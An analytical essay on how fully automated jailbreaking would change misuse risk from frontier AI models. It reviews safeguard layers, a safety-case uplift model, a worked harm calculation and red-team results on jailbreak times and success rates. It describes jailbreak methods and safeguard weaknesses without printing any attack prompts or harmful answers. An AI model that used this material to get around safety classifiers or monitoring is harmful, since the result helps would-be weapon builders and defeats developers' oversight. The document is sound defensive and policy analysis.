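# What fully automated jailbreaking would mean for the misuse of frontier AI models

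## Jailbreaks, safeguards and what full automation would mean

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to give help its developer meant to block. Developers of frontier models, the most capable systems of their day, train them to refuse some requests, such as for help making a biological weapon or breaking into a company's network, and put further safeguards around them. A jailbreak works through the prompt alone, so the attacker needs only the access any customer has.

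People have mostly found jailbreaks by hand, and against a well-defended model this has taken skilled people hours or weeks. Many arguments that a model is safe to release depend on jailbreaks taking that much effort. But the work is shifting from manual engineering to automated search, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper about defences for Google's Gemini models. If an automated attacker (a program, often itself an AI model, that finds jailbreaks without human guidance) could do all of this work for anyone who asked, developers could no longer rely on the difficulty of jailbreaking to stop unskilled people.

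### One answer or a whole field

Jailbreaks differ greatly in how much they unlock. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes minor jailbreaks, which yield answers that the safeguards would have blocked only out of caution, and narrow harmful ones, which unlock one specific dangerous behaviour. The company worries most about universal jailbreaks, which use one method to unlock an entire class of dangerous behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, uses "universal" in much the same way in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. Its testers had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tried.

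The difference matters because a single answer is rarely enough to cause serious harm. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic assumes that a non-expert trying to build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. A jailbreak that unlocks only one of them leaves that person stuck at the next step. Getting all the answers can also be much harder than getting one. In a public challenge that Anthropic ran on an early version of its safeguards, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four got through all eight.

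A jailbreak may also make the model's answers worse, so Anthropic is mainly concerned about "highly effective" universal jailbreaks, which leave the model about as specific and correct as it was before. In the challenge, jailbroken answers to seven of the eight questions contained less of the relevant detail than answers from a model without safeguards. This is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Anthropic points out, participants moved on as soon as an answer passed. The UK AI Security Institute also found that its own universal jailbreaks produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a comparable model with no safeguards. It seems safer to assume that a good jailbreak reduces the quality of answers only slightly.

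### One request and the defences in its way

Suppose that someone with no laboratory training asks a hosted model, one that runs on its developer's servers, how to produce a dangerous pathogen.

Before a request arrives, the developer has already decided which version of the model the account can use. Anthropic puts such access controls first in its list of defences. In September 2026 it released a single underlying model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has additional safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has a different level of safeguards and is for users the company has vetted. To vet a customer in this way, staff check whether its organisation is legitimate, whether it follows the company's policies and how well it protects its own information.

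Vetting customers can show a developer who is asking and why, information that isn't available to any later defence. In hacking, this can be enough to decide whether a request is legitimate, because a tester whom a company has hired to attack its own network types much the same requests as a criminal. Anthropic writes in a description of its cybersecurity safeguards that the difference is who is doing the work and under what authorisation. But vetting doesn't cover what an approved customer later types, and a thief with that customer's credentials gets the same access.

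The person in the example has an ordinary account, so the request goes to the more heavily guarded version. That version has had refusal training, meaning the developer has taught the model itself to decline harmful requests, and it will usually decline if the person asks plainly. An advantage of this defence is that the main model is often more capable than the classifiers around it. The UK AI Security Institute warns that a weaker monitoring model may fail to understand an exchange that the main model understands easily, which leaves refusal training as the only defence. Its weakness is that the jailbreak acts on this same model, so once some wording gets the model to answer, refusal training provides no further check. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that many publicly known universal jailbreaks could get around the refusals of most AI models then available.

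Safety classifiers are separate AI models that read requests and answers as they pass and block those they judge harmful. A classifier that reads the answer can recognize instructions for growing a pathogen even if the request looked innocent or strange. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this band of requests the safety margin. When a Claude Fable 5 user's biology question sets off a classifier, a less capable model answers instead. This happened often enough with ordinary health and educational questions that Anthropic retuned the system in August 2026. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer such switches after the change.

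Classifiers have to work while the user waits, which limits how large and slow they can be. They also tend to cover particular subjects. A company may use them to block biological misuse and rely on refusal training for other kinds.

Account monitoring doesn't have to happen in real time, so the developer can run stronger and slower classifiers over stored conversations and look at everything an account has done over days or weeks. A question about growing a harmless microbe looks like coursework on its own, but may look suspicious if it is the thirtieth such question and follows a string of blocked requests. Finding these patterns requires records, and with Fable 5 Anthropic began to require that it keep customer data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks. It defended the policy in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the notice it issued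 when it took the model offline for nearly three weeks in June 2026. The main drawback of monitoring is that the user may already have the answer by the time the account is banned.

Repair begins when the developer learns of a jailbreak from outside the service, through researchers who collect bounties for reporting jailbreaks or contractors who watch public forums and black markets. Repair is also the only step that uses one attacker's success to protect against the next attacker. In a test that Anthropic described in 2025, engineers had a language model write variations on known jailbreaks and trained a classifier on them. The success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, though putting it into service could take days. Anthropic allowed weeks or months for jailbreaks that exposed deeper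 flaws.

The company had to make such a repair in June 2026, after researchers at Amazon reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says a new classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases but causes more false alarms in routine coding. The 99% figure covers only the reported technique, and automation directly affects how long an attacker would need to find a different one.

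### Three tests of full automation

Researchers use "automated" broadly, even for tools that only an expert can operate. An attack is fully automated in the sense that matters for misuse if it needs no human skill, works on demand against well-defended models, and costs little.

Fully automated jailbreaking would require no skill from the user, who would say what they want and let the software do the rest. Someone would still have to build the tool, probably someone very skilled, but its users wouldn't need to know how it works. Software already outperforms people at some related tasks. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of research papers, reports that GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to attack other models, succeeds more often than human testers. The reported gains are in prompt injection, a related but different kind of attack in which an attacker plants instructions in material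 that a model reads on someone else's behalf.

Working on demand is a stricter condition than having worked once. A jailbreak copied from a forum no longer meets it once the developer patches the flaw. Software that beats only poorly guarded models doesn't meet it either. Automation would change little for those models anyway, since the UK AI Security Institute found that some recent systems could be broken with basic jailbreaks anyone could look up.

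Cost includes fees for failed attempts, time, and any accounts lost to bans. No agreed figure separates cheap from expensive. Almost any lone actor could afford a few hundred dollars. Tens of thousands would deter many of them, but not a well-funded group.

Under a generous definition of "well defended", evidence from the second half of 2026 meets these tests for some frontier models but not others. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) reports July evaluations by FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, in which undirected automated search found universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at an average cost of under $300 each. The same search found none for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A jailbreak counted as universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of five fields of misuse, so it did not have to work in all five.

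The two clean results deserve some caution because the researchers left out attacks that adapt to their target. Attacks on stronger defences have worked before. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (February 2026), Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues reported what they believe is the first fully automated attack to produce universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's system of safety classifiers.

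Fable 5 came out four months later with stronger safeguards, and Anthropic's own figures suggest that they helped. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that the company's automated attacks succeeded in 5.4% of attempts on Fable 5, against 56.6% on the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. The attacks had up to 400 turns to extract help with hacking and could back up and retry when blocked. Most of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on complex and realistic ones. About 100,000 attempts in a public bounty programme produced two jailbreaks that each worked on a specific task, but no universal one. A patient attacker can therefore get some help from even a strongly defended model, but on this evidence cannot yet get reliable help across a whole field.

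### Skill in jailbreaking and skill in the field

A would-be attacker needs to know both how to get the model to answer and what to do with the answer. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks reflects this distinction by scoring how much expertise with language models a jailbreak demands separately from how far the unlocked answers advance someone's hacking ability. A jailbreak can rate high on one and low on the other.

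An automated attacker supplies only the skill in jailbreaking. Any help with culturing a virus, handling a toxic precursor or moving through a corporate network unnoticed has to come from the jailbroken model. The useful measure of that help is uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the model than with the other tools available. A low-skill actor has no expertise in jailbreaking and little in the harmful field, so what they can do depends on how much of the missing knowledge the model can make up for.

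In hacking, AI can now replace a great deal of human skill. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test network called Zero Energy, which security specialists had reviewed and in which nobody had deliberately planted a way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, solved it in all 12 runs. The institute ran the test with the model's cyber safeguards switched off. The result therefore gives a good idea of what those safeguards block, and of what a sufficiently complete jailbreak might make available to someone who could never have done the work alone, but it doesn't show what an ordinary customer can get.

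Biology and chemistry are different because at some point a person has to do physical work with real materials. Written guidance helps with that, and Anthropic's estimate of dozens of questions over weeks or months reflects how much guidance a beginner would want. A beginner may also be unable to spot errors. If a jailbroken model gives five procedures and two of them are wrong, an expert can pick out the bad ones, but a beginner may not. Anthropic's draft scale marks a jailbreak down when the user has to supply that judgement.

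### What is left of each defence

Four questions follow, and eight cases from 2025 and 2026 bear on them.

Refusal training would still stop people who ask directly and give up when refused, even once software can find the wording that defeats it. That group could be most of the people who ever type a harmful request, but it could shrink quickly if a jailbreaking tool became as easy to use as a chatbot.

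Developers layer refusal training, classifiers and monitoring so that a single prompt has to get past all of them, and they expect each layer to add to the attacker's work. That may not be enough to stop an automated attacker, because software can keep trying without tiring. Automation could also make it less useful to fix jailbreaks as they are discovered. In 2025 Anthropic judged that someone building a weapon was unlikely to find or buy a private universal jailbreak, partly because bounty hunters and others would probably find the same jailbreak first and the company could then fix it. A tool that made a new jailbreak for each user would weaken that argument, because other people might never find the same one.

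Automation might make jailbreaking easier to detect through account monitoring. A program that tries thousands of prompts leaves thousands of records, and few honest customers behave like that. Whether this helps depends on how soon the developer acts and whether a banned user can open another account.

Capability removal means building a model without the dangerous ability, for example by leaving material out of its training data. No prompt can draw out knowledge that a model does not have, so the case for removal grows stronger as jailbreaking gets easier. It is strongest for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and retrain. Users can easily strip out refusal training and switch off any classifiers, and the developer cannot fix copies it does not host. The UK AI Security Institute cites early evidence that leaving out certain harmful data can keep a model from learning harmful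 skills while it retains benign ones, but considers it unclear how precise the method can be. Removing what an attacker needs to know would also remove much of what pathogen researchers and network defenders need.

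## A safety case built on the effort an attacker must spend

One way for a developer to decide whether its safeguards are good enough for release is to write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in the setting where people will use it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for an imaginary developer and explains how a judgement of safety can depend on jailbreaking being slow.

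The safety case is meant to show that the assistant, with its safeguards, adds no more than a set amount of expected harm, which a developer could count in deaths or financial damage per year. It assumes that the model would give an attacker real help without safeguards, so the argument rests on the safeguards. The attackers it considers are novices, defined as lone individuals with little or no experience in the harmful field and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice puts more than two weeks into it.

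The hypothetical developer uses refusal training, classifiers that screen requests and answers, identity checks, account bans and a bounty for reported jailbreaks. It also retrains the assistant and the classifiers on newly discovered jailbreaks every 24 hours.

### Measuring the effort

Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask. A red team of contractors and bounty hunters then tries to get the guarded model to fulfil them. Its members may reword a request, split it up, or piece together parts of several answers. A grader scores each result from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's answer).

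For each tester, the developer plots the time spent against the number of requests fulfilled. How the time grows with each additional request matters as much as the total. A tester who needs 40 hours for the first request and ten minutes for each later one has found something close to a universal jailbreak. If every request takes 40 hours, the safeguards are working much better.

Constant bans would interrupt the testing, so the system instead tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their time. To set the penalty, another team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks, and experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that the team can't try.

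Most of these choices make the safeguards look weaker than they would be against a real novice. Testers can start with the easiest requests, and they see a score after each submission, whereas a novice may not know that an answer is wrong. The developer also hires contractors for their skill at evading safeguards and pays them for success. The argument holds only if the testers are, on average, better at evading safeguards than the novices they stand in for.

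### From effort to expected harm

The developer next has to work out whether that much effort would stop people. Clymer and colleagues do this with an uplift model, which compares a world without the assistant to one with the guarded assistant. In each, the expected harm in a year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts, D is the average damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance that an attempt lasting time t succeeds, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep going. The integral is the average chance of success across everyone who tries. The added harm is R with the guarded assistant minus R with no assistant. (The paper's printed formula for the second quantity uses the unguarded assistant's success curve, apparently by mistake.)

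Experts estimate most of these inputs, partly from tests of what the unguarded model can do. The safeguards come in at only one point, as a delay:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here p_pre and p_post are the chances of success with the unguarded and guarded assistant, r is the number of requests, Q is the number a novice makes per day, and E(r) is the time needed to get r requests past the safeguards. Suppose a novice needs 40 answers and asks for two a day. With an unguarded model, the novice has all 40 by day 20. If jailbreaking takes another 60 days, the novice reaches the same point on day 80. The safeguards reduce harm only because some people who would keep trying for 20 days would give up before day 80.

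If jailbreaking is fully automated, E(r) in this equation falls almost to zero. The guarded curve then matches the unguarded curve, and the estimated harm rises to what the model would cause with no safeguards.

### Checking the estimate after release

Far more people can look for jailbreaks once a model is public, and they may share what they find. The imaginary developer therefore keeps its red team working after release. Testers have the same resources as a novice, and they may search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets. If the estimate is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access to the model.

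To check whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes every safeguard useless. In their example run, the risk took three months to cross the limit, because novices still needed time to turn the AI's help into harm. This is reassuring only for harms that develop slowly. Clymer and colleagues call their risk model a toy with highly uncertain inputs, and they leave threats that unfold within days as an open question.

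### Where the argument needs effort to deter people

The uplift model depends most directly on the attacker's effort, because it assumes that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. The authors say that some of their assumptions are false but that a developer can compensate by choosing cautious inputs. That is harder with jailbreaking time, because a cautious estimate is a short one, and if the estimate falls to zero, the safeguards no longer reduce the estimated risk.

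Other steps in the safety case depend on attacker effort less visibly. Bans deter users only if opening a new account takes time. The developer also buys jailbreaks on the black market when they become cheap enough for a novice to buy, which helps only if novices can't make their own. And fifty hours of work by a skilled tester is no longer a cautious estimate of what a novice would need if the novice has software that can do the work in one hour.

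The three-month result assumes that the new jailbreak leaves the number of attempts unchanged and that the developer will restrict access if repairs fail. It doesn't depend on jailbreaking being hard, because the simulation starts with that difficulty removed.

The procedure could still detect automated jailbreaking. Testers may use other AI models, so they can use an automated attacker if one is publicly available. The measured effort would then fall sharply, and the developer would have to act. A private tool is more dangerous because the testers don't have it, so their estimate of the risk stays low while the real risk rises.

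### The people Anthropic set out to stop

In the same month, Anthropic made a similar argument about a real model, Claude Opus 4. It released the model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections than it had used before. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the people it is concerned about as individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. These people could be more capable than the lone novices in the imaginary case. The new classifiers at first covered only biological weapons.

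Anthropic was mainly concerned about a person of modest skill who gets sustained help from the model. It did not aim to stop people from extracting single, commonly available facts, or to prevent jailbreaks that are not universal. Its security measures against theft of the model did not cover state-backed attackers.

Unlike Clymer and colleagues, Anthropic didn't calculate expected harm, because it thought there were no solid real-world statistics to base a figure on. Instead, it committed to putting significant obstacles in the most likely paths to a weapon. It wanted to end a situation in which almost anyone could use a universal jailbreak. An automated attacker that was reliable and easy to use would bring that situation back.

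Anthropic considered seven ways someone might get help despite the safeguards. It thought the most important was a universal jailbreak that an ordinary internet search would turn up, and it expected a highly effective one to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. It judged the other six unlikely, including private jailbreaks, which automation would make easier to get.

Automation would also weaken the bounty programme. Anthropic offered up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, which it calculated as $520 an hour for a skilled person who needed about 50 hours. By February 2026 the maximum was $45,000. A bounty can outbid a criminal buyer, but someone whose software makes jailbreaks on demand doesn't need to buy one. But bounty hunters could use the same software, so Anthropic might hear about more jailbreaks sooner.

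The new safeguards worked fairly well for about their first nine months. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that it knew of no universal jailbreak that had become publicly available since they began, though it had taken longer than it hoped to fix some that researchers reported privately. It rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". In August it changed that February rating to "low", according to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by the blog thezvi (2026).

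The August report also disclosed a gap in safeguards unrelated to jailbreaks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* recounts that the classifiers did not run on traffic from the company's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and many of the vendors who vetted them couldn't have screened out even the less capable actors of concern. Measured jailbreaking effort is a poor guide to risk if some people can reach the unfiltered model without a jailbreak.

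Novices are no longer the only concern. In its June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced actors too. Such groups could already hire people to spend weeks on a jailbreak, so the effort required never protected much against them. Automation makes the biggest difference for people who have neither the skill to jailbreak a model nor the money to hire someone who can.

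### A worked example

The following example is illustrative, and its inputs are made up. It replaces the time curves of the uplift model with a single share of people who can jailbreak, and counts harmful events instead of damage:

added harm = people who try × share who can jailbreak × share whom monitoring misses × increase in the chance of causing harm

Suppose that 1,000 people try in a year, 2% of them can jailbreak the model by hand, and monitoring stops 80% of those. Help from the model raises a person's chance of causing harm from 0.2% to 1%. So 20 people get past the safeguards, monitoring misses four of them, and the added harm is

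1,000 × 0.02 × 0.2 × 0.008 = 0.032 events a year

or about one event every 31 years. If automation lifts the 2% to 90%, monitoring misses 180 people and the result is

1,000 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.008 = 1.44 events a year

which is 45 times as much. To restore the old level, monitoring would have to miss only four of the 900 people who can now jailbreak the model. It would have to stop about 99.6% of them. The step from 80% to 99.6% may not sound enormous, but it means missing one person in 225 instead of one in five.

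The factor of 45 is 90% divided by 2%. If 20% of people could already jailbreak the model by hand, automation would multiply the added harm by only 4.5. Automation therefore makes the most difference to models that are hard to jailbreak now, provided it works on them.

The factor of 45 applies only to added harm. Without any model, the same 1,000 people would cause two events a year (1,000 × 0.002), so the total rises by roughly 70%, from about 2.03 to 3.44. Two events a year is unrealistically high for biological attacks with mass casualties. Dividing both chances of success by 1,000 might be more realistic, and would leave 0.00144 added events a year. The ratio would still be 45, so the example is better for comparing situations than for predicting how much harm will occur.

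### Changing the assumptions

The result is sensitive to who uses the tool, how much the model helps them and how long they can keep using it. The table shows the added events per year when these assumptions change.

| Change to the example | By hand | Automated | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.032 | 1.44 | 45 |
| The tool attracts another 1,000 people | 0.032 | 3.24 | 101 |
| Only 30% can jailbreak, even with the tool available | 0.032 | 0.48 | 15 |
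| Help raises everyone's chance only to 0.3% | 0.004 | 0.18 | 45 |
| Help raises the chance to 0.3% for people who need the tool, and to 1% for the rest | 0.032 | 0.208 | 6.5 |
| Repairs cut off 90% of people who need the tool | 0.032 | 0.173 | 5.4 |
| 30% can jailbreak, those who need the tool gain less, and repairs cut off 90% of them | 0.032 | 0.038 | 1.2 |

The factor of 45 doesn't depend on more people trying, because the example holds the number of people at 1,000. Clymer and colleagues also assume a fixed number of attempts. Easier jailbreaking may not lead to more attempts anyway, since few people want to commit mass murder and a better tool doesn't give others the motive.

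If the tool did attract another 1,000 people, monitoring would miss 180 of them. Each of those 180 would add the full 1% chance of causing harm, because none of them would have tried without the tool. That would add an expected 1.8 events, even if the other 820 gave up.

Slow uptake, by contrast, would reduce the added harm. Some would-be attackers will never hear of the tool, and others may suspect a police trap. Anthropic similarly argued that buying a jailbreak on a black market exposes the buyer to detection. If these obstacles keep the share of would-be attackers who can jailbreak at 30%, the added harm is 15 times the old level instead of 45 times.

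The model may be unable to supply the skills and materials an attacker lacks. AI can provide information, code and planning, but an attacker without a laboratory and practical skill may still be unable to carry out the attack. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites trials in which AI greatly improved novices' written plans for recovering a virus but had no significant effect on whether they completed multistage laboratory work.

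If this limits everyone equally, added harm falls by the same proportion with and without automation, and the ratio stays at 45. But it probably limits some people more than others. People who can jailbreak a well-defended model by hand are likely to be patient and technically able, and may get more out of its answers. Suppose those 20 people gain the full 0.8 percentage points while the 880 who need the tool gain only 0.1. The added harm is then 0.032 from the first group and 0.176 from the second, and the total is about 6.5 times the level without automation. The main weakness of the simple calculation seems to be its assumption that a newcomer with a tool gains as much as someone who never needed one.

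Fast fixes for jailbreaks lower the ratio only if they hinder people who use the tool more than people who work by hand. They might, because jailbreaks from one popular tool could be similar enough for a single fix to stop many of them. Anthropic has found that many of the jailbreaks it knows about exploit overlapping weaknesses. If fixes stop nine in ten of the people who depend on the tool before they get any useful help, added harm is 5.4 times the old level.

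That assumes attackers need help over a long period and cannot find a new jailbreak soon after each fix. In the imaginary case, Clymer and colleagues suppose that a novice gains nothing from more than three answers a day, so a jailbreak that lasts a day yields very little. A novice who could make use of 40 answers collected in one afternoon would lose much less when the fix arrived the next morning. Anthropic thinks novices are more likely to need continuing advice, but says it has no confident view. Real repairs have also been slower than the daily retraining in the imaginary case. In 2025 Anthropic expected ordinary fixes to take one to ten days. If software could find a new jailbreak within an hour of each fix, each fix would interrupt the attacker for at most an hour.

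Automation increases added harm by only about a fifth if uptake is slow, newcomers gain less and repairs are effective. This combination is more plausible for biological weapons than for hacking, which needs no laboratory. Anthropic found that, among accounts it banned for hacking, technical skill no longer separated high-risk actors from low-risk ones. An intrusion may also be over before a repair is made, so the upper rows of the table are probably the better guide for hacking.

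## Refusal training in the UK AI Security Institute's tests

A safety case that relies on jailbreaks being slow needs a measurement of how long they take. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested frontier models since November 2023 and had evaluated more than 30 by December 2025, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Many of those evaluations tested the models' capabilities rather than their safeguards. AISI found a universal jailbreak every time it tested safeguards.

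### Who attacked and what counted as success

The attackers were specialists with good tools. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of them trying to get instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot that the newspaper agreed not to name. The chatbot refused at first, but eventually gave a detailed answer after they used a custom program to send it thousands of questions and prompts. The hours of "expert effort" in the institute's results may therefore include a lot of automated work.

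Some developers also gave the institute help that ordinary attackers would not have. For tests of its biological safeguards, OpenAI supplied versions of its models without some of their guardrails, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off some defences so the testers could examine others separately. With this help, the testers probably found jailbreaks faster than equally skilled outsiders would have.

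In the institute's main comparison, an attack counted as successful if it was universal and got the model to comply with a high share of the harmful requests its developer had trained it to refuse. The institute warns that compliance may not indicate risk, because an answer can be wrong or too hard for a novice to use.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute compared two leading systems released six months apart. Testers asked both for help with biological misuse. An expert needed about 10 minutes to jailbreak the first and more than seven hours to jailbreak the second. The first had a publicly known flaw that the tester only had to find and exploit. The second required a new universal jailbreak, which the institute expects would take a novice far longer to develop.

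Jailbreaking was often much easier for other requests and other companies' models. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), the head of the institute's red team, reported that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological requests but only about 10 minutes for other harmful ones. Recent models from different companies took from 30 minutes to five hours. The institute also found that models answered some harmful requests without any jailbreak.

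Davies describes time as a rough measure. One difficulty is that the institute has developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders made progress, so a defence that lasts seven hours now may be stronger than one that lasted seven hours a year earlier.

The institute found little sign that more capable models resist attacks better, though they might be expected to recognise sooner what an attacker wants. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, with how well they withstood attacks that people devised for a public competition. Differences in GPQA scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). GPQA is a narrow measure of capability, but the result agrees with the institute's broader finding that resistance depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defences. A developer therefore can't assume that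 its next model will resist automated attacks better just because it is more capable.

### The 2026 results

The institute's jailbreak times from 2026 concern hacking. In its April system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported that the institute had developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. It worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI supplied, including in multi-step tasks that the model carries out by itself. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking whether the final version worked.

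OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, often within hours. The jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. The testers again had privileged access, including immediate feedback on what the classifiers had flagged. OpenAI worked to block the jailbreaks the testers reported, but the institute expected further testing to reveal similar ones.

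Six hours is much longer than the 10 minutes that Davies gave for requests outside biology. Defences against hacking may now be closer to those against biological misuse, at least at OpenAI. The comparison is loose because the models and requests differed.

### How much of the gain came from refusal training

The institute attributes the progress to better safety training, real-time monitoring and greater efforts to find and fix jailbreaks, but doesn't say how much each contributed. Other evidence suggests that, until the summer of 2026, classifiers contributed more than refusal training did.

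Part of that evidence is that a single model took five hours to jailbreak for biological requests but 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Refusal training covers many kinds of harmful request, while a company may build classifiers only for biology. If refusal training had provided most of the resistance, the other requests should have taken longer than 10 minutes. This is suggestive at best, since the company may also have trained the model more heavily to refuse biological requests.

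OpenAI's own tests separate the two defences more directly. Experts who kept trying could get past GPT-5.5's refusals on biology, but a classifier identified the high-priority jailbreaks. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in its family, resisted jailbreaks about as well without its classifiers as GPT-5.5 had. Yet OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol's full set of cyber safeguards blocks roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. Most of that improvement seems to have come from safeguards outside the model.

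OpenAI also searched automatically for universal jailbreaks. Under the best one found, the model solved 83% of a set of hacking tasks with blocking switched off and 10% with it on. After further fixes, it solved none.

Refusal training then improved. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that new training methods helped GPT-6 Astra refuse 91.5% of requests in the company's jailbreak tests for hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gain is large against someone who tries once or twice, but smaller against software that keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, a tool would have about an even chance of getting through within eight attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and a model may refuse some requests however often the tool rewords them, but a persistent attacker can still have a good chance of success when the model refuses most attempts.

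### Attacks that need no expert

In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) had four off-the-shelf reasoning models attack nine widely used models without supervision. They reported a 97.14% success rate across all combinations. Because this figure pools the results, it doesn't give the success rate against any one target.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) gives separate figures for better-defended models. The study, which first appeared in June 2026, used an AI model to attack Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. The figures here come from a later revision that added Fable 5.1 and used a new panel of judges for all three models. The 7,826 harmful requests ranged from malware to copyright infringement. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five AI judges rated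 the answer as harmful.

The table shows two kinds of attack that Franco ran on all three models. Adaptive attacks respond to the model's refusals, while one-shot attacks reword the request once.

| Result | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Adaptive attacks that succeeded | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| One-shot attacks that succeeded | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Attempts of either kind that got any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
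| Adaptive successes among attempts that got a reply | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| One-shot successes among attempts that got a reply | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Fable 5 appeared considerably safer than Opus 4.8 against adaptive attacks, but most of its advantage came from replying less often. Among attempts that got a reply, the two models were almost equal. Replying less often is useful protection, but it is also likely to frustrate honest users. Against one-shot attacks, Fable 5 remained much stronger even when it did reply.

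Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5 on both kinds of attack. Some of the difference may be because Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1. But the results don't support the idea that each new release is harder to jailbreak.

It isn't clear how much of this resistance comes from refusal training. Across the two kinds of attack, hacking requests succeeded 9.2% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 0.3% on Fable 5. Anthropic says Fable 5 has classifiers that are effective at detecting such requests, and these classifiers may account for much of the difference. Classifiers could also have caused some of the missing replies.

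At these rates, an automated attacker would fall short of giving a novice everything they need. If a weapon project required 40 answers and the tool had a 5% chance of getting each one, it would get two on average. But a more persistent tool would probably do better, as Anthropic's own longer automated attacks did against Opus 4.8. A universal jailbreak would make the success rate on individual requests largely irrelevant.

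### The case for refusal training

Refusal training still stops people who ask plainly, and it seems to stop many who copy an old jailbreak. Franco tried fixed, well-known disguises about 47,000 times each on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and they worked in 0.17% and 0.04% of attempts, respectively. A person who pastes in a jailbreak from a forum will usually fail, and may not bother to find better software.

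How much this matters depends on the harm. Clymer and colleagues count only attempts that last more than two weeks, so their safety case would leave out most people who give up after one refusal. Stopping casual requests may therefore do little to reduce the estimated risk from mass-casualty weapons. Stopping such requests matters more for harms that someone could cause on impulse with a single answer, such as a threatening message or a simple scam.

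Refusals also help because the developer can see attackers' failed attempts. OpenAI uses such signals both to ban accounts and to identify those it considers higher risk, for which GPT-6 Astra refuses a broader range of hacking requests.

Attacks may leave less evidence than one would hope. In Franco's adaptive attacks on Fable 5, about half of the initial successes came in the first round of rewording. An attacker who wanted one answer and got lucky would therefore leave only a short record, but one who needed 40 answers and had no universal jailbreak would leave a much longer one, because most of the searches would fail.

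Refusal training also applies where no classifier runs. OpenAI's real-time monitoring for severe misuse covers hacking and biological and chemical weapons. In other fields, such as psychological manipulation, a model's own refusals may be the main defence, and they can be weak. Franco's attacks got harmful answers on that topic from Fable 5.1 in 45.6% of attempts.

Classifiers miss some requests even in the fields they cover. OpenAI's monitoring caught 80.6% of high-risk cases in a deliberately difficult hacking test. The company trains its models' biological refusals separately from its classifiers, so that a request that gets past one is less likely to get past the other. Refusal training that is weak by itself can still help here if it fails on different requests than the classifiers do.

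### The case against relying on it

The main objection is that refusal training would no longer separate skilled attackers from unskilled ones. When jailbreaking takes seven hours of expert work, most people who want to misuse the model can't do it. Once a tool does that work, a beginner gets the same answers as a professional. The model may still refuse thousands of times along the way, but the beginner loses only some computing time and perhaps an account.

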